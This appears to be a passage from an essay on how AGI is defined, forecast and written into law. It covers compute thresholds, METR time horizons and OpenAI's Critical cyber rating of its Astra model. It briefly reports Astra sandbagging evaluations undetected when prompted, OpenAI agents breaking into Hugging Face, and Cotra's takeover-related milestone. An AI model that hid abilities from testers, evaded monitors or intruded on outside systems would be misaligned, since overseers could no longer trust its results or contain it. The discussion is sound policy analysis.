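If someone asks her for the chance of "AGI by 2030", she can reasonably say 56 percent. This is the chance that AI will meet a definition picked at random according to her weights, not her estimate for any one of the three definitions.

The chance that AI meets at least one definition can't be lower than 90 percent, because AI has a 90 percent chance of passing the computer tests. The chance that it meets all three can't be higher than 20 percent, because it has a 20 percent chance of meeting the hardest. If AI must meet the easier definitions before the harder ones, the figures are exactly 90 and 20 percent. If the three outcomes were independent, the chance of meeting at least one would be 1 − (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 96 percent, and the chance of meeting all three would be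 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 9 percent.

On her numbers, the chance that "AGI has been reached" will be true by all three definitions in 2030 is at most 20 percent, and the chance that it will be false by all three is at most 10 percent. So there is at least a 70 percent chance that a supervaluationist will call it unsettled, which readers could not work out from the 56 percent figure alone.

A second forecaster might give all three definitions a 56 percent chance, perhaps because he expects AI research either to accelerate enormously or to stall. His total would match hers, but they would disagree about nearly everything else. The first forecaster's total could change without any news about AI. If she decided that people mean the hardest definition more often, and office jobs as often as before, and so swapped the weights of 0.3 and 0.2, her total would fall to 49 percent.

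A forecast that doesn't define AGI is also hard to grade. A common measure of error, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. If by 2030 AI has met the first two definitions but not the third, her separate forecasts will score 0.01, 0.25 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. Her forecast of 56 percent will score about 0.19 if the judge decides that AGI has arrived and about 0.31 if the judge decides it hasn't, so her grade will depend on the judge's definition.

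### Separate forecasts and ranges

The simplest remedy is to publish all three probabilities. Readers can then use the one that matters to them, and critics can see whether they disagree about AI or only about the meaning of "AGI". Separate forecasts also make mistakes easier to catch, such as giving an earlier date for every task than for every occupation.

RAND's review recommends separating three stages: when a capability first exists, when people widely use it, and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The distinction can also matter to decisions. In war games from 2024 cited in the review, officials' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

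Asking several versions of a question about AGI takes more work, because each version needs its own criteria and enough people willing to answer it. AI may soon make this much easier. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. They could answer thirty versions of a question about AGI in an afternoon. But researchers don't yet know how well this skill carries over to more unusual questions, and about a year earlier AI did significantly worse on questions that depended on something else happening first. There is also no record of settled forecasts about AGI for people or AI to learn from.

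Another remedy is to give a range of dates instead of a single year. The latest Metaculus forecast for general AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036. That range covers only the middle half of the probability, so forecasters see a 25 percent chance that general AI will come after October 2036.

A range of dates can mean two things. If a forecaster says "2028 to 2036", she may have one definition in mind and be unsure when AI will meet it. Or she may be fairly sure that AI will meet an easy definition in 2028 and a hard one in 2036. More evidence could narrow the first kind of range, but it can't remove the second, because AI would still meet the two definitions at different times. A forecaster can avoid the confusion by giving a separate range for each definition.

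### Milestones that replace AGI

Some forecasters would rather ask about something more specific than AGI. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed the milestone of a "self-sufficient AI population". AI would reach it when AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. They would have to run power stations, repair buildings, mine quartz and manufacture chips, mostly by operating robots.

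Cotra thinks machines that could outlive us might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. She expects many people who say that AGI already exists to find this forecast crazy, and she counts that as an advantage because it makes the disagreement hard to miss. Two people can both say "AGI by 2030" without noticing that they expect very different things.

She also chose the milestone because it bears on her main concern, whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own power supply would soon shut down. But she warns against waiting until AI is self-sufficient to take precautions, since it could take control while still relying on people for physical work.

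Cotra's milestone depends partly on deployment. People might go on running power stations for years after AI could do it. She accepts this because she expects the AI industry to automate itself within about two years of being able to. She also expects an ambiguous period in which a few people still do occasional jobs and nobody knows whether the work could continue without them. The only decisive test would be to remove those people, so a forecasting site would have to rely on expert judgement.

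Automated AI research would probably come earlier, and it matters because it could speed up other advances. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on it with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The researchers asked them how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, after hypothetical advances in AI's ability to do research. Such questions help people plan by connecting an advance they might observe with its probable effects.

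AI companies know best how much of their research AI does, but most of their records are private. RAND's review also warns against treating more automated work as proof of faster progress. If new ideas are getting harder to find, companies may need more automation just to keep up their current pace. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder is also hard to test, because no company is likely to have to choose between its human programmers and its AI.

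In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a third milestone, the "point of no return", which is the day when people trying to reduce the risks from AI can no longer reduce them much. It may be the most important date for those people, because it is their deadline, and it could come well before AI meets any definition of AGI. But it is very hard to forecast or recognise, because they could lose their influence gradually and might realise it only years later. To estimate the date, a forecaster would still have to predict more specific events, such as AI taking over most AI research. The idea is more useful as a reason to act early than as a forecasting question.

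### Asking how much instead of when

Forecasters can avoid a threshold by predicting a quantity. The best known is METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with a given success rate. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. At a 50 percent success rate, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

When the Forecasting Research Institute began its spring 2026 survey, the record at the stricter 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours. The institute asked experts how high the record would be by the end of the year, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

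The institute also asked when AI would reach eight hours at 80 percent. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Getting from 3.1 hours to 8 takes log₂(8 / 3.1), or about 1.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, AI would get there in early 2027, three years before the experts' median. The trend could slow, but forecasters have tended to be too cautious about such measures. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic.

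The main advantage of a continuous measure is that it gives forecasters rapid feedback. They can find out within months that their forecasts are too slow and correct them, whereas someone who predicts AGI in 2050 may wait decades to learn whether they were right.

But a time horizon doesn't show when AGI has arrived. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what horizon would be enough even for the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would be. That is one reason they now prefer to extrapolate the speed-up of programmers, as described earlier. They also use AI companies' revenue. Each of these numbers measures only one thing, and AI that can write software for a month without help may be no better at caring for a patient.

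A broader measure is the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute asked its panel where AI would rank in 2040. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. These forecasts are informative without requiring a date for AGI. The levels are vague, though, and two historians could easily disagree about whether AI's effect was closer to that of electricity or agriculture.

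### Letting a panel decide

A panel can deal with cases that nobody foresaw when writing the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question depends on whether more than half of its panel agrees that AGI exists. The institute surveys the panel monthly, so this method could produce a fairly exact date. If 48 percent agreed in May and 52 percent in June, AGI would have arrived in June by this rule, even if AI had barely changed between the two surveys.

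The drawback is that people have to forecast the panel's opinions rather than AI itself. A forecaster who expects AI to meet the definition in 2035 might answer 2038 because she thinks the panel will take three years to admit it. The answer also depends on who is on the panel, especially over several decades.

This arrangement has already caused confusion. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each. It first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. But suppose a forecaster is certain that 30 percent of the panel will choose rapid progress and 70 percent moderate. She would answer "30 percent" for rapid progress, even though she is sure most of the panel will reject it. The institute revised its report after readers noticed the mistake.

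### Criteria that are too literal or too loose

Resolution criteria are too literal if a system can meet them without having the ability they are meant to test, or has the ability but fails on a detail. The exam questions in Metaculus's general AI question are an example of the first problem. RAND's review cites a study in which GPT-4 could supply a missing answer option for 57 percent of those questions, which suggests that it had seen many of them in training. A model could therefore reach 90 percent partly from memory. Even a system that passes all four tests might not be able to act independently enough to replace workers, according to an analysis summarised by Longterm Wiki.

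Literal criteria can also make AGI seem closer than it is, because passing a few checkable tests is usually easier than satisfying the broad idea of AGI. According to RAND's review, this probably makes forecasts on prediction sites earlier than those in expert surveys.

The opposite fault is leaving too much to interpretation. Metaculus accepts a robot that builds "the equivalent of" the model Ferrari, and a Turing test "sufficiently similar" to the one it describes, if its administrators consider the test well designed. This flexibility is sensible, because it would be absurd to reject a robot for building a model Porsche instead, but forecasters have to guess how generous the administrators will be. The system must also pass the Turing test "reliably", yet a single demonstration is enough, so it is unclear how reliable the system has to be.

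Adding detail to a forecasting question can prevent disputes, but it tends to create more ways for a system to miss on a technicality. Adding flexibility reduces that risk but leaves more room for argument. It helps to state the question's purpose, decide some borderline cases in advance, and say who will settle the rest. For example, *Montezuma's Revenge* would be less of a problem if Metaculus had said whether the AI may pause the game.

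### What the April 2026 review recommends

RAND's review advises policymakers to spend less effort on predicting when AGI will arrive and more on preparing for a range of possible futures. It rates forecasts of specific years as weak evidence, because nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI and small changes to a model's assumptions can move the predicted date by decades. It treats the growth of computing power and investment as more reliable, along with the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates.

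To build a track record, it proposes regular tournaments on events 6 to 24 months away, with standard question formats and criteria so that results are comparable. Organisers could then give more weight to the people and methods that do best. Todd's results suggest this is worth doing, since the superforecasters' success at predicting world events did not carry over to AI. A good record on short-term questions may not carry over to AGI either, but it is better evidence of skill than a forecaster's confidence.

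The review also recommends making forecasts conditional on decisions. An official who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance still doesn't know whether anything she does would change that chance. Estimates of the chance with and without a particular policy would be more useful to her.

Finally, the review recommends choosing in advance what evidence would make people reconsider their plans. It suggests two triggers: AI completing several-week software projects without help, and AI doing more than half of AI research. Both are easier to check than AGI, though "more than half" of research still needs a definition. The review recommends against having these triggers set off policies automatically, because it is hard to know years ahead what a threshold will mean or what the right response will be. It notes that AI had already passed professional exams and one supposedly difficult benchmark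 after another, but none of these achievements alone had changed policy dramatically.

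## How laws and safety rules can use gradual thresholds

A forecaster who doubts whether AGI will exist by 2030 can publish a probability, but under a law, a company either has to file a safety report on a given day or it doesn't, even though the AI it is building improves in small steps. Legislators faced this problem long before AI. Most countries let people vote from their eighteenth birthday, although judgement matures gradually.

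The main laws on advanced AI do not use the word "AGI". They base duties on things officials can count, mainly the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model.

### The European Union's two lines

The EU's AI Act applies to "general-purpose" models, which must show "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is nearly as vague as most definitions of AGI, though it sets a much lower bar. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the act, therefore added a numerical threshold. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a model normally counts if it can produce language, images or video and its training took at least 10²³ calculations. The threshold is only a guide, so a model trained with fewer calculations can still qualify,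 and one trained with more can fall outside the definition if it only forecasts the weather.

The EU AI Act places heavier duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text in force since July 2026, the law presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then deal with dangers of large-scale harm. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control among these dangers.

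A threshold of this kind really does supply a day. Training takes roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token, or piece of text, that it processes. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. If Meta's computers ran at a steady pace, the model crossed the EU's threshold a little over a quarter of the way through its training, and Meta's engineers could have identified the afternoon when it happened.

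Developers can also predict when they will cross the threshold, and the law relies on this. The European Commission's *Article 52* explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), citing the guidelines, notes that the notice can therefore fall due before training ends, so nobody has to wait for the finished model and debate how intelligent it is.

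A model that crosses the line is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its developer may argue that it lacks them, but has the burden of showing it. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, either on its own initiative or after a panel of scientists alerts it. It weighs criteria from an annex to the act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such as the model's size, the quality of its training data and the kinds of input it handles.

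The number is a proxy for a definition that shifts as models improve. The act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model could therefore drop out of the category because its rivals improved, even if it remained just as able to help someone attack a power station. A threshold set at a fixed level of danger would avoid this problem, but it would require a test of how dangerous a model is.

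### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. A developer above that threshold has the fullest duties only if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. If their revenue for the year passes $500 million in June, the developer becomes a "large frontier developer" on the following January 1.

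New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold by how much a developer had spent on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| Law | Computation used in training | Other test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | The Commission can designate models below the line | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
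| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report incidents |

Revenue is a good measure of whether a company can afford a compliance department, but a very poor one of danger. A well-funded laboratory that trains an enormous model and sells nothing would escape the fullest duties in both states, and a company's revenue can collapse while its models remain just as capable.

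### What operations measure, and what they miss

Computation has advantages as a legal test. Developers have to budget for it, so they know the figure early, and two people who calculate it honestly will get roughly the same answer. Historically, models trained with more computation have also tended to be more capable in general.

But the relationship between computation and ability keeps changing. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take 5 × 10²⁴ in 2027, and the EU's presumption would cover the old model but not its equally capable successor. Something similar has already happened with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. It used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of Llama's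 total and a third of the EU's line, yet DeepSeek reported that its model beat Llama on most benchmarks.

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, describes the act's training-compute threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary, but two years after the act became law, it is still 10²⁵ floating-point operations. It isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. As training gets cheaper, lowering the threshold would let it keep catching the same abilities, but a growing number of ordinary models exceed it, which is a reason to raise it.

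Training compute totals also leave out anything that happens after training. For example, the harness that sharply raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 added nothing to the model's training compute.

Newsom made a related objection in September 2024, when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that also set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. He thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same number. The two decisions can be reconciled because a crude threshold does less harm when little depends on which side of it a company falls. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and exposed them to lawsuits over serious harm, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their safety plans, follow them and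 report accidents.

SB 53 also uses a crude threshold to obtain better ones. The state counts operations to identify large developers, which then test their models for particular abilities. Each developer's published framework has to explain the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI (2026) published such a governance framework in May 2026, applying parts of its existing safety rules to the requirements in California and the EU.

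### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, already set two main levels for each dangerous ability. A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important computer systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. General intelligence is not part of either condition, so a system that could only break into computers would qualify.

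On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. Twenty-five days later, it concluded that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describe the evidence.

The automated tests were the weaker part of it. ExploitBench asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra scored 100 percent, but some of the answers were probably in its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI then assembled 20 flaws that had become public only that summer. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

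OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack widely used software in a laboratory, giving it the source code and standard tools but no hints. After 29 hours, it had broken out of a browser's protections. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

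An outside firm, Irregular, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra failed against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Whether Astra met the definition depends on "many" and "well-protected", which are as vague as any word in OpenAI's charter. A browser, an operating system and Irregular's collection of phones and databases might or might not count as many important systems, and Irregular's idea of a fully hardened target was apparently stricter than OpenAI's. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have found grounds to. OpenAI treated a borderline case as meeting the definition, which is the safer way to err, though a company that sells security tools may also benefit from its model having a fearsome reputation.

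### What the rating set in motion

OpenAI began taking precautions with the August 7 announcement, before it had decided that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and extended automatic monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computation as the work being monitored.

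OpenAI also stopped some of its training for two weeks in August, but this was because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, not because of the rating. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. It released Astra on September 3, at first limiting the model's most advanced security functions to a small group of testers.

Goldstuck found Brockman's talk of AGI at the launch rather loose, but acknowledged that the Critical rating was one reason for the restrictions. Although the rating's boundaries were also vague, OpenAI's engineers knew what they had to do because the company had written down the consequences beforehand.

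Rating each area separately also allows a different answer for each. On a test of predicting how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve, Astra scored well below the level that OpenAI treats as a provisional sign of Critical ability in biology. A single verdict on whether Astra was AGI would have had to combine that result with the cybersecurity one.

The arrangement's obvious weakness is that OpenAI writes the rules, grades the tests and can change both. Its Safety Advisory Group, which recommends the safeguards, is made up of company leaders. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. The same revision let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid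 AI Race* (AI News).

The scale has also run out of levels for cybersecurity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, described the top level, Critical, as sounding extremely high, but a model reached it within a year and a half. A later model could be ten times better at breaking into computers and get the same rating. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

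### Where official documents do use "AGI"

At least one American law uses the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026. The committee's work includes developing policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and assessing whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI. It must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI.

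An earlier bill, U.S. Senator Mike Rounds's *S. 2604* (2025), proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" and defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The final law dropped both the name and the definition.

The omission does little harm, because nothing in section 1535 starts or stops when AGI arrives. The committee can study what an enemy might do with very capable machines without settling which machine is the first AGI. According to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), one senator suggested that the committee identify China's most influential people in AI and find out what sabotage of an advanced model might look like, neither of which requires a date for AGI's arrival.

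Other official texts define AGI differently. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, which it described as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan offered an amendment to the next defence bill with a definition that focuses on dangerous abilities. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) defines AGI as matching human experts across many fields, including biological weapons, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement. A machine that could do every office job in America but refused to discuss pathogens might therefore meet Rounds's definition of AGI but not Harrigan's.

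Harrigan's amendment would also have the Defense Department define its own "tiers" of AGI to guide what it buys and what intelligence it collects. This is sensible, because officials who have to act on the concept need more than one level.

### Dating a recession and declaring an emergency

Economists and health officials have had to date gradual changes for decades, and they have gone about it in nearly opposite ways.

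In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when recessions begin and end. It looks for a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It weighs employment, income, spending and production without a fixed formula, and it waits to announce these dates because early figures get revised. On December 1, 2008, it announced that the economy had peaked in December 2007. In September 2010, it announced that the recession had ended in June 2009.

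These dates work well for historians but come too late to serve as warnings. Congress approved tax rebates in February 2008 and extra unemployment benefits that June, while the committee was still studying the figures. Economists who want a faster signal use cruder measures, such as Claudia Sahm's rule, which signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. The rule can be wrong. The United States met its condition in July 2024, but Sahm herself doubted that a recession had begun.

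The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an emergency under its legal rules on January 30, 2020, when there were 98 known cases and no deaths outside China. Its director-general first called the outbreak a pandemic on March 11, when there were more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries, but that statement had no legal standing.

Many governments nevertheless reacted more strongly to the second announcement. An independent panel later described February 2020 as a lost month, in which too many countries waited to see what would happen. The WHO had made its legal declaration early and on limited evidence, which is appropriate for a precaution, but it could only recommend measures. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone designing a threshold for AI. People responded to the familiar word "pandemic", and "AGI" might work the same way, drawing attention months after the more useful warnings.

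The WHO's experts were divided when they met in the week before the declaration. The rules offered only an emergency or nothing, so they suggested that the organisation consider an intermediate level of alert. The amended rules, in force for most countries since September 2025, do have a second level, but it is a "pandemic emergency", which ranks above the ordinary kind.

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August resembled the WHO's approach more than the economists'. It started precautions when it could not rule out the ability, and the confirmed rating came later. A committee could later spend a year establishing which version of Astra first had the ability without making anyone less safe.

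### Early and cheap, late and certain

How much evidence a rule should demand depends on what the rule will cost. Suppose a measure costs *C*, and prevents damage worth *D* if an AI has some dangerous ability. If the chance that it has the ability is *p*, the measure is worth taking when *p* × *D* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*D*. With invented figures:

| Measure | Cost | Damage prevented if the ability is real | Worth taking when the chance exceeds |
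|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | $10 million | $1 billion | 1% |
| Restricted release | $100 million | $1 billion | 10% |
| Halting training for months | $600 million | $1 billion | 60% |

If the evidence raises the chance to 2 percent in March, 15 percent in June and 70 percent in November, the three measures should start in three different months. The AI need not have acquired the ability in any of them. The calculations are crude, because nobody can estimate the cost of a catastrophe precisely and a very large *D* would justify halting training on a slight suspicion. But they give a reason for graduated duties other than compromise.

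*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that different policies call for different kinds of evidence. Safety rules should respond to what AI can do and whether that shifts the balance between attackers and defenders. Help for workers can wait for measurable changes in jobs and wages. On that advice, a government could be right to tighten security around AI laboratories years before it reforms unemployment insurance.

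### The case for a single trigger

A rule with several thresholds can be disputed at each one. Each threshold also needs a test, someone to run it and someone to hear complaints. The European Commission unit that evaluates advanced models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It can check one number for every company far more easily than ten abilities at four levels each.

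A single trigger also helps rivals act together. Suppose three companies would each stop training at some point if the others did, but none wants to stop alone. With a series of thresholds, they can keep disagreeing about which one they have reached. If all three have accepted one public threshold beforehand, each has a reason to expect the others to stop on the same day.

If each step on a ladder of thresholds brings slightly more capable AI and slightly more monitoring, a company may never reach a step at which it has to ask whether to go on. This is the same problem as the heap of grains, where no single grain seems to make the difference. A bright line forces somebody to decide whether to continue.

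These are good arguments for having a bright line somewhere, especially for the largest decisions, such as stopping a training run, but they aren't arguments for drawing it at AGI. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft once used AGI as its trigger and left the verdict to an expert panel, and the companies had to replace that arrangement. A rule such as "stop if a model can copy itself to outside computers and resist removal" would be just as clear-cut and much easier to check.

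A graduated scheme is a collection of single triggers, and each duty can have its own sharp threshold and start date. Lawmakers can drop the idea that all the duties must begin together, and they have largely done so already. Developers of the most advanced models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, as it explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

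### Gaming the line, and moving it

When a duty begins at a sharp threshold, some companies will stay just below it. A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could trim it to 9.9 × 10²⁴ with very little loss in the model's ability, or split the work between two subsidiaries. The drafters blocked the easier ways to avoid the rules. The EU counts cumulative computation, California includes fine-tuning and the revenue of affiliates, and the European Commission can designate models whose developers deliberately stay below the threshold.

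A company can evade a capability threshold by never testing for the ability, so a rule has to require the testing as well as the response. A model might also hide an ability during testing. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to underperform deliberately on evaluations, Astra could do so without the monitors noticing, though there was no sign that it had done this of its own accord. Test results depend on the model's effort but a count of operations doesn't, which is a good reason to keep the compute threshold even after better tests exist.

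Aguilera Briones's questions about definitions, such as who gains from the verdict and who certifies it, also apply to thresholds. OpenAI's rating of Astra does badly on these questions because the company both gains from the rating and certifies it, although it did bring in Irregular and publish that firm's less flattering results. The EU does better because the Commission decides, 60 independent experts can alert it to a dangerous model, and a developer can contest the classification. Six months after the Commission designates a model, the developer can request a reassessment if it has new reasons.

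It is harder to decide who should have the power to revise a threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can make them, and legislation is slow. OpenAI can rewrite its framework quickly, and its 2025 revision showed that a company can use that freedom to drop a risk as well as to add one. A reasonable compromise would let a regulator tighten a threshold immediately but require it to wait, publish its reasons and hear objections before loosening one. Companies would lose some money during the delay if the threshold turned out to be too strict, and they could fairly complain if the review never happened.
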